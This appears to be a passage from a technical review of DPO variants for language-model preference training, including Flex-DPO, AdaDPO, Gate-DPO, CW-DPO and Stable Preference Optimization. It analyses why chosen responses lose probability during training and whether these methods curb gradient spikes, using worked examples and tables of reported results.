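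| Cosine between gradients | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Length of a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | −2.25 | 1.80 |
| 0.5 | +0.25 | −1.50 | 1.32 |
| 0.8 | −0.20 | −1.05 | 0.92 |

The chosen response loses probability in the row with the smallest gradient. This failure differs from a gradient spike because the alignment between the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses both lowers the chosen response's probability and makes the two gradients cancel. A clipping threshold may therefore never take effect while that probability falls. Mouiche and Bahi likewise argue that the chosen response can lose probability without a large gradient norm.

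Jian and colleagues also state that the difference between the two probabilities never shrinks. This is true of log-probabilities but not of the probabilities themselves. In the last row, if the chosen response has a probability of 0.5 and the rejected one 0.001, the chosen probability falls about 95 times as much as the rejected one, so the difference shrinks.

Any probability that some responses lose during training must go to others. Jian and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on correct and incorrect answers to 11 × 12, leaving out the starting model's most probable answer, which was not one of the preferred ones. DPO made the correct answers more probable and the incorrect ones less probable, but it also raised the probability of the omitted answer. In Mouiche and Bahi's experiment, the most probable outputs gained 5.85 in log-probability, while chosen, rejected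 and unrelated responses all became less probable. They call this concentration of probability the squeezing effect.

### Separate weights and a supervised term

Yan and colleagues group three symptoms under the name 3D-properties: the rejected response's probability drops drastically, training degrades into suppressing rejected responses, and probability disperses to responses outside the dataset. In their toy experiment, the chosen responses became more probable early on, then less probable as responses outside the dataset gained probability.

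They again rely on derivatives with respect to probabilities, where the rejected response's derivative is larger by the factor π(y⁺)/π(y⁻). Yan and colleagues contrast DPO with reward models, whose gradients they call balanced, but they differentiate the reward model's loss with respect to its scores. The counterpart of a score in DPO is a log-ratio, and DPO's gradients with respect to log-ratios are just as balanced. The alignment between a and b explains the falling probabilities better than the ratio of the two probabilities does.

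Their method Flex-DPO gives each response its own constant:

L = −log σ(β⁺ · log[π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β⁻ · log[π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)])

The chosen log-probability now changes in proportion to β⁺‖a‖² − β⁻(a·b). With the gradients in the last row of the table, β⁺ = 0.1 and a reduced β⁻ of 0.08 give +0.004, so the chosen log-probability rises slightly instead of falling. The corresponding value for the rejected log-probability is −0.06, so it still falls.

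In tests on Chinese poems with β⁺ fixed at 0.1, performance peaked at a β⁻ of about 0.08 and declined at lower values. For mathematics, a β⁻ of 0.01 also beat plain DPO. Yan and colleagues suggest that a very small β⁻ makes DPO resemble supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, which generalises less well.

Unequal constants do not reliably reduce the gradient norm. In the example, the length of β⁺a − β⁻b is 0.092 with both constants at 0.1, 0.072 with β⁻ lowered to 0.08, and 0.089 with β⁻ at 0.01. Past a certain point, lowering β⁻ increases the length because the lost cancellation outweighs the reduction in β⁻b. With unequal constants, the gradients of tokens in a shared opening also no longer cancel fully, so a long opening can add a large gradient.

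Yan and colleagues also consider adding a supervised term, −γ log π(y⁺ | x), to the loss, where γ now sets the strength of this term. The term raises the chosen response's log-probability with a constant coefficient, whereas DPO's coefficient shrinks as p approaches 1. At β = 0.1 and p = 0.99, DPO's coefficient is 0.001, so even γ = 0.01 is ten times as large. The term directly counters the fall in the chosen response's probability, but it adds another gradient that also grows with response length.

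The training data also matter. Yan and colleagues compared training on responses from Baichuan2-33B with training on responses from elsewhere, and had GPT-4 grade the trained models' solutions to mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of solutions that received full marks.

| Source of chosen / rejected responses | Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan2-33B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 32.2 | 44.5 |
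| 33B model / 33B model | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Dataset / 33B model | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| 33B model / Qwen | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Dataset / Qwen | 26.8 | 46.6 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that responses from sources other than the model being trained harm DPO. However, the 33B model scored only 0.9 points lower when trained on responses from two outside sources than when trained on its own. They never trained the 13B model on its own responses, but reused the 33B model's because they considered the two models' outputs similarly distributed. The 13B model's gain may therefore come partly from learning from a stronger model.

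The evidence for Flex-DPO consists of task scores, which do not show that separate constants or a supervised term reduce gradient spikes.

### AdaDPO strengthens the chosen gradient

AdaDPO also starts from derivatives with respect to probabilities. In Chen and colleagues' example, the policy gives the chosen response a probability of 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02, and the reference gives both the same probability. The derivative for the rejected response is therefore five times as large as for the chosen one. AdaDPO makes the two derivatives equal by multiplying the chosen response's β by a detached ratio, here 0.10/0.02 = 5.

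A larger derivative does not necessarily mean a larger change in probability. If these are two one-token responses, and a DPO step raises the chosen token's logit by a small amount s and lowers the rejected token's by s, the chosen probability rises by 0.092s and the rejected one falls by 0.022s. Plain DPO therefore already raises the chosen response's probability more than it lowers the rejected one's.

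Chen and colleagues acknowledge that DPO is balanced in log-probabilities and that AdaDPO deliberately unbalances it. If the pair coefficient is fixed and the remaining probability is spread thinly over other tokens, a ratio of 5 makes the gradient with respect to the logits 3.3 times as long. They therefore cap the ratio at 2, which keeps the gradient to about 1.5 times its original length. The cap limits the coefficient of one response in the loss rather than clipping the gradient.

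The version of AdaDPO used in the main experiments computes the ratio from length-normalised log-ratios, so every ratio starts at 1. The ratio reaches the cap when the average log-ratio per token is 0.69 higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one. For two 200-token responses, that is a log-ratio gap of 139. A gap of 14.45 between the same responses gives a ratio of only 1.07, so AdaDPO hardly differs from DPO until the policy has moved far from the reference model.

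Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with 16 combinations of learning rate and β for each method. The table gives the best results.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2 raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 28.5 | 28.8 | 26.3 |
| DPO | 46.4 | 44.5 | 42.9 |
| AdaDPO | 48.3 | 46.1 | 41.5 |

AdaDPO's 1.9-point lead in length-controlled win rate is about the same as the 1.8-point standard error for one model, and DPO scored higher on Arena-Hard. Across all 16 combinations, AdaDPO had the higher length-controlled win rate in 13 but the higher raw win rate in only 9. Its answers were shorter in 12, which suggests that much of its advantage comes from shorter answers rather than from answers that the judge prefers without the length adjustment.

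The cap matters more than Chen and colleagues suggest. At β = 0.01, the best length-controlled win rate was 43.7 with a cap of 1.5, 44.2 with 2, 40.5 with 2.5 and 34.9 with 10. The drop between caps of 2 and 2.5 is nearly twice AdaDPO's lead over DPO, although they describe performance as robust between 1.5 and 2.5.

They also report that training became unstable with caps above 5, which fits the larger gradients calculated above. AdaDPO has not been shown to reduce gradient spikes, and its extra coefficient can enlarge them. Chen and colleagues suggest that AdaDPO may also counteract the falling probabilities of chosen responses, but they leave this to future work.

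### Gradient-Gated DPO weakens the rejected gradient

Mouiche and Bahi reduce the push on a rejected response once it has become improbable. Their method, Gate-DPO, multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a detached gate:

L = −log σ(β[r⁺ − g · r⁻]), with g = σ(α(s − τ))

Here r⁺ and r⁻ are the log-ratios of the two responses, and s measures how probable the rejected response is under the current policy. In the sequence version, s is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities, α is 50 and τ is 0.10. The gate is then 0.99 at s = 0.20, 0.50 at s = 0.10 and 0.08 at s = 0.05.

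The token version sets s to the 10th percentile of the token probabilities and lowers τ to 0.005. Because s cannot be negative, this gate never falls below 0.44, whereas the sequence gate can fall to 0.007. The token version therefore intervenes much less strongly on a very improbable response.

The gate also changes the margin, which in turn changes the push on the chosen response. The pair from the first worked example, for instance, has log-ratios of −11.90 and −26.35, with β = 0.1.

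| Gate | Margin | Pair coefficient | Push on chosen, β(1 − p) | Push on rejected, gβ(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain DPO) | 1.45 | 0.19 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.047 | 0.023 |
| 0.08 | −0.98 | 0.73 | 0.073 | 0.006 |

With a gate of 0.08, a pair that plain DPO treats as fairly easy counts as misranked. The weight on the rejected response's gradient falls by about 70%, while the weight on the chosen response's gradient almost quadruples. If the two gradients are perpendicular and equally long, the norm of the pair's gradient rises 2.7-fold. For a given pair of response gradients, this norm remains bounded because neither weight can exceed β.

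The next table gives average changes in log-probability on held-out data for Pythia-410M, which Mouiche and Bahi trained on 5,000 dialogue pairs. Cal-DPO, another baseline, adds penalties that pull both log-ratios towards fixed targets.

| Method | Change in gap | Chosen | Rejected | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −9.43 | −7.82 |
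| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −6.74 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, sequence | +8.48 | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, token | +8.90 | +1.30 | −7.60 | −3.86 |

Gating prevents the average loss of probability on chosen responses in this experiment. A smaller gap alone does not explain this, because DPO after additional supervised training had a gap of only 8.86 and still lowered chosen responses by 12.20. However, Cal-DPO achieves nearly the same result without a gate.

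Gate-DPO also raised the probability of chosen responses in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. Plain DPO lowered chosen responses by widely varying amounts, 6.24 for Qwen1.5-7B on the dialogue data but only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B. Mouiche and Bahi trained for five or six epochs rather than the single epoch common in DPO, which may exaggerate these declines.

The gate needs a suitable threshold. When the sequence version was combined with additional supervised training and τ was set to 0.03, the gate barely activated on Pythia-410M, and chosen responses still lost 5.42. The effect on response quality is uncertain. Gated models won between 52.0% and 68.7% of comparisons with their ungated versions in all 32 settings, but each setting used the same 30 prompts.

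The gate does not seem to reduce the gradient norm. The closest measurement is the average of β(1 − p), which Mouiche and Bahi tracked during training. For Pythia-410M on the dialogue data, it fell by 43.5% under DPO and by 24.8% with the sequence gate. The gate kept this coefficient larger in seven of eight combinations, as they intended, because a larger coefficient sustains learning on the chosen response. The gate protects that response's probability, but the experiments do not show that it prevents gradient spikes.

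### CW-DPO's cooling weight

Zhang, Cai and colleagues, in *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models*, use a similar gate for models that answer questions about images. Their method, CW-DPO, multiplies the rejected log-ratio by

w = σ((ℓ − ℓ_floor)/T)

where ℓ is the rejected response's average log-probability per token, ℓ_floor is a threshold and T sets how gradual the change is. At T = 1, this simplifies to s/(s + s_floor), with s the geometric mean probability from Gate-DPO and s_floor its value at the threshold. The weight is one half at the threshold and 0.09 at a tenth of it. Unlike Gate-DPO's gate, it approaches zero as the response becomes less probable.

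Zhang and colleagues attribute gradient spikes to easy rejected responses that keep large gradients despite a negligible loss. The pair coefficient cannot cause this, because it shrinks along with the loss. But an improbable rejected response can still have a substantial loss if it was also improbable under the reference policy and the gap has hardly changed. The cooling weight reduces the push on such responses from the first step.

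Before preference training, CW-DPO has a supervised stage that includes rejected responses. As written, the constraint in this stage requires the average negative log-probability of these responses to stay above a minimum, which prevents them from becoming too probable. Zhang and colleagues instead describe it as keeping them from becoming too improbable.

Their main results are better image captions, higher accuracy on visual questions, better calibration and convergence in half as many steps. These support the two-stage method as a whole, but none of them measures gradient spikes or the chosen response's probability.

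### Stable Preference Optimization

Jian and colleagues combine preference training with continued supervised training. Their bilevel method, so called because one optimisation problem sits inside another, minimises

L_DPO + λ(L_SFT − L*_SFT) + γ · max(0, ‖b‖ − ‖a‖)

L_SFT is the supervised loss on good responses, and L*_SFT is the lowest value it could reach with the adapter weights held fixed. The code estimates L*_SFT by taking several supervised steps on a copy of the main weights, then updates both the main weights and the adapters on the full objective. Much like Yan and colleagues' supervised term, the λ term raises the absolute probability of good responses.

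The last term penalises a rejected gradient b that is longer than the chosen gradient a. If ‖b‖ is below ‖a‖, then a·b is below ‖a‖², so a small DPO step makes the chosen response more probable. Jian and colleagues say the term guards against raising the rejected response's probability, but guaranteeing that would require ‖b‖ to be above ‖a‖.

Although this term contains gradient norms, it does not limit their size. Two gradients of length 100 incur no penalty, while gradients of lengths 1 and 2 do. The optimiser also has to differentiate the norms, which requires second derivatives and extra computation.

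On the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 44.3% after supervised training. Adding DPO lowered this to 35.4%, while Stable Preference Optimization raised it to 49.3%. For Llama 3.2 1B, the scores were 50.5%, 49.6% and 54.4%. In the 11 × 12 example, the probabilities also changed more stably under Stable Preference Optimization than under DPO. The extra supervised training may account for much of the gain in accuracy. Neither the accuracies nor the probability curves show whether gradient spikes became smaller or rarer.
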